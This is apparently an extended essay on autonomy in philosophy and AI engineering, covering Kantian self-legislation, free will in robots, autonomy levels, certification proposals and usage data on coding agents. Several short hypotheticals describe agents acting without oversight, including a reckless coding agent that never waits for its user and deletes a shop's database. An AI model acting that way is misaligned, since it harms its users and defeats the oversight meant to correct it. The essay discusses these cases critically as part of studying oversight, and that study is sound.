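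Kleingeld and Willaschek argue that the paradox rests on a misreading, because Kant never says we give ourselves the basic moral principle. On their reading, we should act *as if* we were giving particular laws, such as the law against lying, but the principle behind them is a fundamental principle of reason, which nobody enacted and nobody imposed from outside. This avoids the paradox, but it means that an autonomous agent does not make its most important law.

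### Laws that come with being an agent

Korsgaard gives a similar answer and explains in more detail where the basic laws come from. *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* summarises her view that to act is to make yourself the cause of some end. This requires that you take some suitable means to the end, and that the action come from you and not from a force working in you. Korsgaard connects the first requirement with the rule that anyone who wills an end must will the means, and the second with the categorical imperative.

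Someone who says they are determined to get fit, but never does anything about it, is at best wishing for fitness. Following the law of taking means to one's ends is part of willing something, so a person can break that law without first having adopted it. Pinkard's dilemma assumes that the agent adopted its first law at some point, either for a reason or for none. If the law comes with being an agent, the agent never adopted it and cannot repeal it except by ceasing to act.

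Korsgaard also avoids one of Hooker and Kim's difficulties. A person's attempt to will something may fall short of the standards for willing and still be an attempt, just as a leaky boat is still a boat. Bad actions can therefore still be actions, though defective ones.

O'Shea objects that this reply explains why people have to legislate but gives them too little guidance about what to legislate. Korsgaard holds that people get their reasons from practical identities, such as being a brother, a vegetarian or a philosopher. Everyone needs some such identity, and Korsgaard argues that whoever recognises this must also value rational agency itself. Morality then excludes some identities and requires others, but it does not help somebody decide between learning German and following hip-hop, or how much time to give to either. O'Shea argues that little besides consistency and the person's own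 endorsement can guide such choices, which brings back some of the arbitrariness that Korsgaard wanted to avoid.

The reply also applies only to agents in Korsgaard's demanding sense. People have to be agents of this kind because they can always step back from an inclination and ask whether to act on it. The delivery robot shows that a machine need not be, since it compares the strengths of its drives and acts on the result without asking whether it should. The philosopher David Enoch makes a related objection by imagining a "shmagent", which does something very like acting but does not accept the standards that come with being an agent. He argues that telling a shmagent it is not a real agent gives it no reason to become one.

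### A circle without a first step

The biological reply is that self-government can be circular without being defective. Khurana takes from Kant the idea that an organism is both cause and effect of itself. In a cell, the membrane makes possible the reactions that produce it, so no one part laid down the law for the others. Every cell alive today came from an earlier cell, and the earliest cells presumably formed from chemicals without a plan, so the circle had a beginning in time that did not require anyone to choose a law.

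This rules out the first lawgiver by changing what "law" means. A bacterium's organisation determines how it responds to sugar, but the bacterium cannot consider whether to do something else. Khurana replies that a living thing has a standard, set by its own form of life, as well as a pattern of behaviour, since it can be healthy or defective. But Khurana also raises a worry, going back to Hegel, that living things may be laws to themselves only "for us". We can see that a bird with a broken wing is not as it ought to be, but the bird does not grasp this as a norm. Kant did not use organisms to explain the autonomy of the will, and he held that an autonomous will must not let its living nature determine what it does.

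A candle flame makes the problem worse because it comes close to meeting Di Paolo and Iizuka's definition, yet it no more governs itself than the random walker does. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, and the burning vapour produces the heat, so each process needs the other. Di Paolo and Iizuka acknowledge a similar limit in autocatalytic cycles, sets of chemical reactions that keep one another going. These cycles meet their definition but do not provide a basis for talking about behaviour or agency.

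Khurana (2013), in *Paradoxes of Autonomy*, looks for a solution in shared practices. People usually learn the norms they live by through taking part in a practice, rather than by enacting them, and gradually make them their own. A child learns to speak without first deciding to accept the rules of grammar, and may later argue about those rules or help change them. This is a plausible account of how people acquire norms, but we still need to know how making a norm one's own differs from merely getting used to it.

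### What a self-governing machine would need

Wheeler's account helps show what each reply leaves out. It starts from three aspects of control that the philosopher Margaret Boden considers essential to autonomy, each of which comes in degrees. For full autonomy, Wheeler adds that the agent must work out its own life-plan and change it as it learns more. The table applies these conditions to a bacterium and to an imagined version of the delivery robot that can examine its own rules but judges them by standards its designer fixed.

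| Condition | Bacterium | Robot that examines its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Experience shapes the mechanisms that direct its behaviour | To a small extent | Yes, if it can learn |
| It generates these mechanisms itself, instead of getting them from a designer | Yes | Mostly not |
| It can reflect on these mechanisms and change them | No | Yes, within the fixed standards |
| It arrives at its own life-plan and revises it | No | Only within the fixed standards |

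The biological reply meets the second condition but neither of the last two. Korsgaard's reply has the opposite weakness. It describes an agent that reflects on its principles, but a designer could build such an agent and choose the practical identities that give it its reasons.

Meeting the second condition is not enough for autonomy. Wheeler mentions Craig Reynolds's simulation of virtual birds, in which each bird follows three simple rules about its distance and speed relative to its neighbours. Although none of the rules is about flocks, the birds form a flock that organises itself and steers around obstacles without having a plan.

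Wheeler leaves open what would make a life-plan the machine's own, because an answer seems to require a theory of the self and perhaps of consciousness. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that a robot's history of being engineered could undermine its autonomy even if it had every capacity moral agency usually requires. Wheeler asks the easier question of whether a machine could take on new beliefs, desires and values in response to evidence. Some neuroscientists think the brain does this by Bayesian inference, a method of revising probabilities that is already common in AI.

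The method works well for beliefs. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that late medicine harms patients. A nurse then complains about a late delivery, which the robot considers 90% likely if the hypothesis is true and 10% likely if it is false. The new probability is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

The robot now has good reason to believe that late medicine harms patients, but no reason yet to care unless it already values their health. It could treat "patients' health matters" as another hypothesis to update, but it would first need a view about what counts as evidence for a value, and its designer would probably have supplied that view.

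Wheeler suggests that a machine able to plan its own life might be safer than today's self-driving cars and weapons, because it could reflect on how its actions affect people. But its life-plan would have to be based on understanding and empathy, and Wheeler concedes that a fully autonomous machine might have psychopathic tendencies instead. Hooker and Kim would have to say that such a machine was not truly autonomous.

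## Autonomy as free choice

An agent is autonomous in the free-choice sense when it could have done otherwise and the choice was up to it. An agent might meet this definition even if it did not choose its own preferences or make its own laws. For example, a nurse who never decided to care about patients can still decide which of two wards to visit first. Hadley, in *Free Will and Physics*, quotes a stricter version from the philosopher Robert Kane, who adds that the choice must originate in the chooser and "not in anything over which we have no control".

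Courts rely on something like this. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) notes that judges treat a premeditated crime as the offender's free act and the harm a sleepwalker causes as an accident, even though the same person might do both.

Suppose the delivery robot can deliver a parcel to the floor above by lift or ramp, and it takes the lift. By this definition, it acted autonomously only if it could have taken the ramp and the decision was its own.

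### Determined or random

Either the robot's complete state and inputs fix its choice of the lift, or they do not.

If they do, the robot could not have taken the ramp in exactly that situation. In a deterministic world, the situation itself followed from earlier ones, going back to before anyone built the robot. Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument applies this reasoning to people. *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument* (Birch, 2020) summarises it this way: nobody can change the laws of nature or the initial conditions of the universe, and if determinism is true, everything we do follows logically from them.

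If an agent's state and inputs do not determine its choice, two robots with identical goals, beliefs and sensor readings could act differently, one taking the lift and the other the ramp. Nothing about either robot would explain the difference, so the choice looks random.

Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, explains the problem with the coin toss without relying on the vague word "random". Suppose the robot correctly works out that the lift is better but still has a one in ten chance of taking the ramp. Whenever it takes the ramp, it does what it has good reason not to do. Lowering the chance to one in a million makes the harm negligible, but only because the indeterminism hardly ever has any effect. Some philosophers reply that the agent still causes the undetermined act and therefore controls it. Kokko answers that such control does not help the agent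 act on its reasons.

If the two routes are equally good, tossing a coin to choose between them doesn't hurt the robot's performance, but it doesn't give the robot any more control either, because both results serve its goal equally well.

### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle raised a problem for the theory that acts of will make movements voluntary. On this theory, the robot chose the lift freely because it first willed to take it. If that act of will is itself voluntary, it needs an earlier act of will, which needs another, without end. If it is not voluntary, it is hard to see how it could make the resulting movement voluntary.

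An engineer could easily reproduce this problem in software by making the robot run a routine called DECIDE before every movement. If running DECIDE must also be a free act, the robot must first run DECIDE-TO-DECIDE, and another routine before that, without end, so it never moves. Unlike the earlier regress, which concerned the standards by which an agent chooses, this one concerns the act of choosing, so it arises even for an agent that is content with its standards.

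Ryle concluded that people who call an act voluntary are not reporting a hidden event that came before it. They are usually interested in whether the person knew how to act differently and whether anything prevented them from doing so. Other people can often find out both.

### A rational part and a random part

In *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007), Eric Sanchis tried to build free choice by combining the two sides of the dilemma. The paper defines autonomy for one attribute of an agent at a time, such as its ability to move or to copy itself. An agent is autonomous with regard to an attribute if it can choose nondeterministically among several policies for using that attribute, and can change policy while running.

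Sanchis's example is a program that travels around a network of Linux computers, collects the names of the users logged in on each, and emails the results to its owner. It has two travel policies. Under random transfer, it draws the next computer at random. Under circular navigation, it follows a route that ends where it started. Its choice module works in two stages:

1. A deterministic function keeps the current policy if it is still in progress, and selects a new one if it has finished.
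2. A random function then leaves that policy alone with probability Pr₁, replaces it with random transfer with probability Pr₂, or starts an "empty policy" with probability Pr₃.

The empty policy means not travelling at all, and in this program it ends the run. If Pr₃ were 5%, the program would have a 36% chance of still running after twenty uses of the module (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

Sanchis argues that the agent needs both stages, because it would be an ordinary program with only the deterministic function and would behave chaotically with only the random one. The random function also prevents somebody who controls all the inputs to the first stage from dictating where the agent goes.

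That protection can be useful. A security robot that varies its rounds at random is harder for burglars to avoid. But here the robot, or its designer, has a good reason to randomise, and the random numbers are a means of acting on it.

*A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* turns the design into a definition of free will. In its example, an agent has to travel up to ten kilometres. It drives if it is raining, cycles if the sky is grey and walks if the weather is fine. After this predictable choice, a switch may start a random draw among driving, cycling, walking and staying put. Suppose the switch operates 20% of the time and all four results are equally likely. On a fine day the agent then walks with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × ¼ = 0.85, and takes each of the other three options with probability 0.05.

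A twenty-sided die with "walk" on seventeen faces and the other options on one face each would give the same behaviour on fine days. Two more dice would cover grey and rainy days. On any given day, either the weather or the random draw determined what the agent did, so combining the two has not produced a third kind of choice.

Sanchis could answer that the order matters, because the agent first reaches a judgment and then questions it. The switch may stand for an intuition or a change of mood, and the agent may not know what triggered it. But this moves the freedom into the switch, where the same dilemma applies, because the agent's state and the influences on it either determine when the switch operates or do not.

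The random-walker objection also applies to a slightly modified walker. Sanchis does not require the deterministic part to reason, so it could simply be the rule "keep going the same way". A walker that followed this rule, but sometimes randomly stopped or changed direction, would meet all the design's requirements.

### An agent that resists prediction

Hadley, a physicist, gave an agent the goal of being unpredictable. The agent decides whether to drink a cup of water. It becomes thirstier the longer it goes without drinking, and it is somewhat lazy. It compares a pseudo-random number with a threshold that depends on its thirst, so it usually, but not always, drinks when thirsty. Hadley then added a factor called independence, which the agent satisfies by resisting attempts to predict it. If somebody says "You will drink the water", the agent becomes less likely to drink.

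In a blind test, a questioner put ten such stimuli to a person and a computer behind a screen. In half the tests the person made the decisions, choosing actions and explanations from preset lists, and in the other half the person relayed the computer's decisions. The questioner identified the decision-maker correctly in 7 tests out of 19. Someone guessing at random would do that badly or worse about 18% of the time, so the result is no evidence that the questioner could tell them apart. However, the test was small, and the lists left the person little opportunity to do anything the computer could not.

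In a later version, Hadley proposes testing for free will by challenging an agent to do something it would otherwise almost never do. For example, a right-handed person can sign with the left hand. Hadley argues that when people say they could have done otherwise, they mean that they would have acted differently in another mood or if somebody had challenged them, not that they might have acted differently with every atom in the same place. Understood this way, the claim can also be true of a deterministic machine.

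This is a sensible account of what people often mean, but resisting predictions is a poor sign of self-government. A parent can get a contrary toddler into a coat by announcing that nobody is going to wear one today. Somebody who knows about Hadley's independence factor can steer the agent in the same way, by predicting the opposite of what they want. Even a NOT gate, which outputs the opposite of its input, makes every prediction fed into it false, although an observer who writes the prediction down instead will always be right.

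### Options for a deterministic robot

Compatibilists hold that an agent can have free will even if the world is deterministic. John McCarthy wanted a version of this idea that would be useful in robots. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) set out to design a program that works out which strategy will achieve its goal. Such a program has to reason about what it can do, including actions it will not take.

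One definition of "can" treats the world as a set of connected machines. Suppose someone cut the wires that carry a delivery robot's commands to its motors and sent the motors other signals. If some sequence of signals would take the robot up a ramp, the robot can go up the ramp, even if its own program was bound to choose the lift. An engineer can check this claim, but the definition is very broad, since it also implies that a thermostat can leave the heating off in a freezing room.

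McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, sets a stricter requirement. One part of the agent must compute the possible actions and their consequences, and another part must choose the action it prefers. The options come from a nondeterministic theory, in which the robot might take either the lift or the ramp, but the choice between them is deterministic. If the robot expects the lift to take two minutes and the ramp five, it takes the lift. It can still represent the ramp as something it could have done, which helps it learn from a delay. McCarthy (2000) also treats free will as a matter of degree and summarises the idea as "I can, but I won't".

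Sanchis objects that a chess program fits this account perfectly, since it generates the legal moves and chooses the best. Sanchis presents a different model and says it excludes the program. But the program would come much closer to fitting that model if it sometimes played a random move instead of its best one, and this change would make it play worse without making its choices any freer.

List offers a more ambitious defence, on which the options are really open and not merely items in the robot's calculations. An agent has free will if it meets three conditions:

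- It acts on goals and beliefs.
- It has alternative possibilities to choose from.
- Its goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does, so that it would not have acted in that way without them.

List argues that a machine with deterministic hardware can still meet the second condition, because whether a system is deterministic depends on the level at which we describe it. Suppose two states of the robot's memory differ in a single bit, and both count as "waiting on the ground floor with a parcel for upstairs". One leads the robot to the lift and the other to the ramp. Each memory state has only one possible successor, but the state described in terms of parcels and floors has two, so the future is open at that level.

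This alone would mean that a pseudo-random generator has options if we describe it without mentioning its seed. List therefore attributes free will to a system only when treating it as a choosing agent explains its behavior better than any alternative. A thermostat does not qualify, because a mechanical explanation is simpler. A simple chess computer does not qualify either, because we can describe it as a function from each position to the next. List concedes in a footnote that we may still need the program's goal to define this function.

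*Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) applies similar conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and a means of acting. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela examined Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and an imaginary military drone called Spitenik. He finds that both seem to meet all three conditions, and that we have to assume such agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them.

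### Objections to agent-level freedom

If free will depends on which explanation works best, a robot could lose it because engineers developed better tools. Suppose a company can explain its robot only in terms of goals and choices, and then develops software that gives a simpler explanation by tracing every decision through the code. By List's test, the unchanged robot may no longer qualify as having free will. List can reply that a good explanation is only evidence of a real capacity, but then we need to know what that capacity is, apart from the explanation.

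Kokko argues that List's account avoids determinism but leaves the agent's choice to chance. If the agent-level description includes all the robot's reasons and both routes are still open, the robot may take the ramp even when everything it knows favours the lift. If only the lift is open, the robot is deterministic at the agent level too. Kokko proposes keeping the options open until the agent has considered them, then letting its reasons determine which it takes. The resulting agent is very close to McCarthy's robot.

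Birch revives the consequence argument against List by connecting the two levels:

1. Given determinism, the physical past and the laws of nature fix the robot's physical state.
2. The robot's physical state fixes what the robot does, described as an action.
3. The robot cannot change the past, the laws or the way its actions depend on its physical state.
4. The robot therefore cannot do anything else.

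List avoids this conclusion by defining what an agent can do relative to its past as an agent, leaving out the physical details. Birch objects that this definition assumes the point in dispute, that free will is compatible with determinism. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, Gebharter (2019) argues that physical determinism rules out alternatives for the agent, given assumptions List's approach is committed to.

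Birch's argument assumes that an agent can do only what is physically possible given the exact physical past, a premise compatibilists can reject. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, doubts List's agent-level view but defends the broader strategy of arguing that determinism rules out one kind of possibility while free will needs another. An engineer who says that the robot could have taken the ramp usually means that the ramp was clear and the motors worked. That can be true even if determinism holds, but whether it is enough to make the choice "up to" the robot remains open.

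In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models have free will, for reasons that do not depend on determinism. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and usually draws one at random. Engineers can adjust the randomness of the draw with a setting called temperature. If a model gives "lift" a probability of 0.73 and "ramp" 0.27, halving the temperature changes these to about 0.88 and 0.12. Always taking the most likely token removes the randomness. Keshet argues that this randomness does not make a model the author of what it produces.

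List would agree with Keshet that randomness is not freedom, but they disagree about what else freedom requires. For Keshet, an agent's states must mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to treat its actions as its own commitments. A person can be mistaken about the temperature, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only broken. Keshet classes language models with the thermometer, even when they compare several lines of reasoning before answering. List asks only whether beliefs and goals explain what a system does. Observing whether a system takes the lift or the ramp will not settle this disagreement.

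### Internal and external choice

Computer scientists have an exact notation for who settles a choice. Tony Hoare set it out in *Communicating Sequential Processes* (1985), a book on programs that interact. It contains two ways of combining the robot's two actions:

- External choice, written (lift → STOP) □ (ramp → STOP), leaves the selection to the environment.
- Internal choice, written (lift → STOP) ⊓ (ramp → STOP), leaves it to the robot, and the environment has no say.

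The arrow means "and then", and STOP means the robot does nothing further. The difference appears when a dispatcher opens only one of the two doors.

| Door the dispatcher opens | Robot with external choice | Robot with internal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | Takes the lift | Takes the lift, or waits at the ramp for ever |
| Ramp | Takes the ramp | Takes the ramp, or waits at the lift for ever |

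Internal choice captures part of the phrase "up to it", since the dispatcher can block the robot but cannot choose for it. It does not specify how the robot chooses, so the symbol ⊓ covers a coin toss, a comparison of journey times and a decision the designer has not made yet. A robot that always takes the lift also correctly implements the internal choice, because it never does anything the description forbids. The notation therefore does not guarantee that the finished robot could have taken the ramp.

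### Seeing to it that

Philosophers have developed a logic that makes this possibility explicit. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and others based it on a branching tree, in which each path is one complete history of the world. At each moment, an agent's choice narrows down the histories that can still happen. In the version called deliberative, an agent sees to it that something is the case if two conditions hold:

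1. It is the case in every history that the agent's present choice leaves open.
2. There is some history, open at the moment of choice, in which it is not the case.

Suppose the lift may break down after the robot has made its choice, while the ramp is reliable.

| Robot's choice | Lift works | Lift breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | Parcel arrives on time | Parcel arrives late |
| Ramp | Parcel arrives on time | Parcel arrives on time |

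A robot that takes the ramp sees to it that the parcel arrives on time, because taking the ramp guarantees this and the parcel could have been late if the robot had chosen differently. A robot that takes the lift does not see to it, even if the parcel arrives on time, because the lift could have broken down. If the lift could never break down, neither choice would count as seeing to it, because the parcel would arrive on time whatever the robot did.

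This is a good way to separate what an agent brings about from what happens around it. But the logic takes the branches as given and doesn't explain why the agent follows one rather than another. A robot that picked the ramp by tossing a coin would also see to it that the parcel arrived on time. If we treat a random walker's moves as its choices, a walker that steps clockwise from cell 3 sees to it that it is in cell 4.

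Determinism is also a problem for this logic, because in a deterministic world only one history passes through each moment. The second condition therefore always fails, and nobody ever sees to anything. To use this logic for a robot with a deterministic program, an engineer has to define the branches using a less detailed description, such as one that includes parcels and routes but not the contents of memory. Birch would object that the robot cannot actually take the extra branches.

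## Autonomy as acting without human control

Most engineers call a system autonomous to the extent that it decides and acts without human supervision, which is a simpler idea than free choice or self-made laws. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a highly autonomous agent as deciding and acting on its own, and a less autonomous one as frequently pausing for approval.

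One can apply this definition without settling whether determinism is true or where a machine's preferences came from. A hospital that buys ten delivery robots needs to know how many people must watch them and who could stop one that went wrong. The definition bears directly on those questions. Proof that the robots chose their own goals would not help answer them. The definition also avoids the regress objection, because it doesn't require a robot to have chosen its own standards.

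The random walker is a harder counterexample to exclude. Nobody supervises its moves, so it acts without human control as completely as any machine can. Defenders of the definition can answer that the walker makes no decisions, but then they have to define a decision. In practice, engineers usually start with a machine built for some task and ask how much of the task it does alone.

"Without human control" is also ambiguous. If a driver supervises a self-driving car for an hour without touching the wheel, the driver hasn't controlled the car but could have at any moment. The car is autonomous under some definitions but not others.

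### Autonomous from whom, and for what?

*Autonomy in Multi-agent Systems* (Carabelea, Boissier and Florea, 2004) treats autonomy as a relation, as Castelfranchi and Falcone do. An agent X is autonomous from Y for p in context C if Y does not impose X's behaviour regarding p in that context. Y can be a user, another agent or an organisation, and p can be a goal or a choice of action.

The context matters because the delivery robot may be autonomous from the staff in choosing its route on an ordinary day, but not during a fire alarm.

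*Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, by Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos, makes a similar point about cars. A car that drives itself may still let the passengers choose the music, so it is autonomous in one function and not in another. The paper notes that SAE, the engineering society that publishes the standard levels of driving automation, also advises against the phrase "autonomous vehicle".

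The relational definition leaves "impose" vague. A clerk who orders the robot to take the long corridor clearly imposes that route, but it is less clear whether closing a door on the short corridor, or falsely reporting that it is flooded, also does. If only direct orders count, the robot would remain autonomous even while someone controlled its route by manipulating what its sensors detect. If every decisive influence counts, the designer who wrote the route planner imposes every route.

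"Context" is just as flexible. Unless someone fixes the context in advance, almost any machine can qualify as autonomous. For example, a remote-controlled robot is autonomous from its operator in the context where the operator is not using the controller.

### Four levels over a stream of inputs

Kugele and colleagues replace "impose" with something an engineer can record, the messages that a user sends. Time runs in steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, u(t) is whatever the user sends at step t, and ⟨⟩ means that the user sends nothing. They define four levels:

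| Level | Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, non-autonomous | ∀t: u(t) ≠ ⟨⟩ | The user sends something at every step | A robot under remote control |
| A1, intermittent | ∀t ∃t′, t″ > t: u(t′) ≠ ⟨⟩ and u(t″) = ⟨⟩ | After any step, there will be another with input and another without | A robotic vacuum cleaner that sometimes gets stuck and needs rescuing |
| A2, eventual | ∃t ∀t′ > t: u(t′) = ⟨⟩ | After some step, the user never sends anything again | A vacuum cleaner that learns to avoid getting stuck |
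| A3, full | ∀t: u(t) = ⟨⟩ | The user never sends anything | A vacuum cleaner in rooms whose floors and obstacles its designers fully anticipated |

Each level applies to a particular context, such as a drone flying in winds of no more than 4 on the Beaufort scale. The wider the context, the harder it is to reach a high level. Kugele and colleagues expect systems will usually need to learn from their users' interventions to get from A1 to A2.

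The formulas are precise enough to show that a machine that works alone at step 1 and receives input at every later step doesn't fit any of the four levels. They also concern an unlimited future, which no finite log can cover.

The second level is very broad. It includes a machine that receives input every second minute and one that receives input once in a million minutes, or about every 1.9 years. Kugele and colleagues therefore add a ratio:

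α = (number of steps up to t without user input) / t.

The first machine scores 0.5 and the second 0.999999, which matches the intuition that the second is much more autonomous.

However, the ratio depends on the length of a step, so the same machine with the same user can be placed at different levels. Suppose the user sends a command once a minute. If each step lasts a minute, every step contains a command, so α is 0 and the machine is at level A0. If each step lasts a second, 59 out of 60 steps contain no command, so α is about 0.98 and the machine is at level A1.

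*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) describes a measure that avoids this problem by counting decisions instead of time:

R = (number of mandatory human approvals) / (number of consequential decisions).

If the delivery robot makes 40 consequential decisions in a shift and has to ask permission for 4 of them, R is 0.1 however long a step is. But somebody has to choose which decisions count as consequential. If every small turn in a corridor counted, R would be close to 0.

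Neither measure accounts for what the messages contain. "Take this to the third floor" leaves far more to the robot than "left a bit", but each is one message. Kugele and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that information theory might help.

### Alarm clocks and stuck robots

An alarm clock needs no input after somebody has set it. Kugele and colleagues concede that it technically reaches A2 or A3, but note that such devices are less complex and sophisticated than the systems they have in mind. However, the formulas don't measure sophistication or include anything the machine does, so a random walker that receives no messages is also fully autonomous.

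More seriously, the definitions in words don't match the formulas. In words, an eventually autonomous system reaches a point after which no input is "needed anymore to fulfil the mission goals", but the formula requires only that the user give no input.

If the delivery robot jams a wheel in the lift door on its first morning, while all the staff are on holiday, it needs help at every step from then on but never gets any. The formula classes it as fully autonomous because u(t) is always empty. But a robot that never needs help drops to A0 if a clerk presses "continue" at every step.

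We can repair the formula by including the goal. We call a system fully autonomous for a goal in a context if it achieves the goal in every run in that context without user input. The jammed robot no longer meets the definition, because in at least one run without input the parcels never arrive. The anxious clerk's robot does meet it, because it would also succeed if the clerk left it alone.

The alarm clock still meets the repaired definition if its goal is to ring at seven. The random walker also meets it if we give it a goal it cannot fail to achieve, such as staying on its ring. We therefore learn little about a machine from the repaired definition until we know how demanding its goal is.

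*Minimal Oversight* (2026) proposes a graded version called autonomy time, which is how long a system can be expected to run without human intervention before its quality falls below a set minimum. In the simplest model, quality fluctuates randomly but falls at a constant average rate, so the autonomy time is the initial margin above the minimum divided by that rate. If the robot starts by delivering 95% of parcels correctly, the minimum is 80%, and it loses one percentage point a week as the building changes, its autonomy time is 15 weeks. Time the robot spends stuck in the lift door does not count towards the total.

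### One coding agent on two scales

Developers of AI agents have proposed their own levels of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names each of its five levels after the user's role. The paper treats the level as a design decision, so the same agent can operate at any level without changes to its model or tools.

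Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop charges sales tax twice, and to fix it.

| Level | User's role | How the coding agent works |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The programmer looks for the fault and decides what to change, and the agent explains or completes code on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | They share a plan and divide the work, and the programmer can edit or take over the agent's part at any time |
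| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the programmer for advice, such as whether to round the tax on each item or on the total |
| L4 | Approver | The agent makes these choices itself and stops only if it is blocked or needs a password or permission for a consequential step, such as releasing the fix |
| L5 | Observer | The agent finds the fault, fixes it and releases the new version, while the programmer can only read the logs or use an emergency off-switch |

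The user can be another AI agent, so a coding agent that takes every instruction from a managing agent is at L1, even if no human has looked at its work for months. Under the definition at the start of this section, the same coding agent would be highly autonomous.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt SAE's levels for cars into a scale from A.0 to A.5. The coding agent has restricted autonomy (A.1) if it can do only one task by itself, such as completing a line of code. It has partial autonomy (A.2) if it can do several tasks but the programmer must be ready to take over at any time. At A.3, it does most of the work and relies on the programmer for critical decisions. At A.4, it does everything in certain circumstances, perhaps whenever the shop's automatic tests cover the faulty code, and the programmer oversees the rest. A fully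 autonomous agent (A.5) does everything without oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, at A.3 when it has tools, and Waymo's driverless cars at A.4.

The two scales can classify the same agent differently after someone changes a setting. Suppose our coding agent can fix nearly any fault alone, and its company starts requiring a programmer's approval for every edit. Feng and colleagues would lower its level, since the programmer is now much more involved. Its level on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is less clear, because most of that scale's levels describe what a system "can" do, and the agent can do as much as before. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do accept that changing how people deploy an agent can change its classification.

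*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) ties autonomy more closely to ability. It measures how complex a task an agent can reliably handle without human help, using the agent's success rate at each level of complexity. By this standard, a very capable agent that has to ask permission for everything is still highly autonomous. The measure is useful for judging what would happen if the company removed the approval step, but it doesn't show how much control people have now.

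*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares several autonomy scales, whose labels don't match. At the second level of Morris and colleagues' scale, the AI is a consultant to the human, but at the third level of Feng and colleagues' scale, the human is a consultant to the AI. A buyer who asked for a "consultant-level" agent could get either. The second-highest level of the OECD's scale covers systems that act on their own unless a human steps in to stop them. If pressing an off-switch counts as stepping in, Feng and colleagues' fully autonomous agent belongs at that level rather than at the top.

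### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body, such as a government institute or a non-profit organisation, issue certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent will not exceed that level. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. The certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it after, for example, giving the agent access to a new database.

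To find an agent's level, they suggest an assisted evaluation:

1. The evaluator chooses a success threshold, T, and runs the agent on a set of tasks without any help. If it reaches T, it is at L5.
2. If it fails, a user gives the kind of help that belongs to L4, such as approvals. If it now reaches T, it is at L4.
3. The evaluator keeps adding help, one level at a time, until the agent succeeds.

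An agent's level can depend on the choice of T. Suppose the coding agent fixes 70% of faults alone and 90% when a programmer answers its requests for approval. The agent is at L5 if T is 60% but at L4 if T is 80%. The procedure would also put an agent that succeeds alone at L5 even if its user could interrupt and redirect it at any time, although the description of L5 rules out such controls.

The evaluation has a worse problem if the certificate is meant to limit what an agent does. A reckless coding agent that never asks for help and often deletes the shop's database would fail the first round because its work is bad, and the later rounds because it makes no use of the user. The evaluation would never rate it L5, although it acts throughout as if it had no user. A certificate that sets a ceiling therefore has to test whether the agent waits for help, which is different from whether it needs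 help.

### How long agents run alone

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much people let agents act on their own. The usual unit is a turn, which starts with a user's message and ends when the agent stops.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, from one week in June 2026. The median turn lasted 63 seconds, and one in ten lasted more than six and a half minutes.

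These times are short for systems that people often call autonomous, but time is a poor measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, so it would count as less autonomous by this measure. Anthropic accepts that turn length is an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly for this reason.

Liu and colleagues also report that the agent, not the user, initiated 87% of the calls to the language model. If we treat each call as one step, Kugele and colleagues' ratio is therefore about 0.87. If we use one-second steps instead, a median turn with a single message at the start scores 62/63, or about 0.98. The ratio would rise further if we included the minutes between turns, when the agent is idle because its user is reading or away. This is the same flaw as in the stuck robot example, since the ratio counts time spent waiting for a person as autonomous work.

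*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined the size of the tasks people give OpenAI's Codex. The share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Somebody who runs three agents can't watch each one closely, so this suggests that people are supervising agents less closely even where turns are short.

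In Anthropic's data, new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. Whether this made the agent more autonomous depends on whether we measure autonomy by how often users approve its actions or by how often they interrupt it.

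*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rated 30 deployed agents on a scale from L1 to L5 and found that most operate across a range of levels. Chat assistants were mostly at L1 to L3, while agents that operate a web browser were at L4 or L5 and gave users little opportunity to intervene during a task. Only 20 of the 30 agents had documented ways to pause or stop them.

### When nobody retains authority

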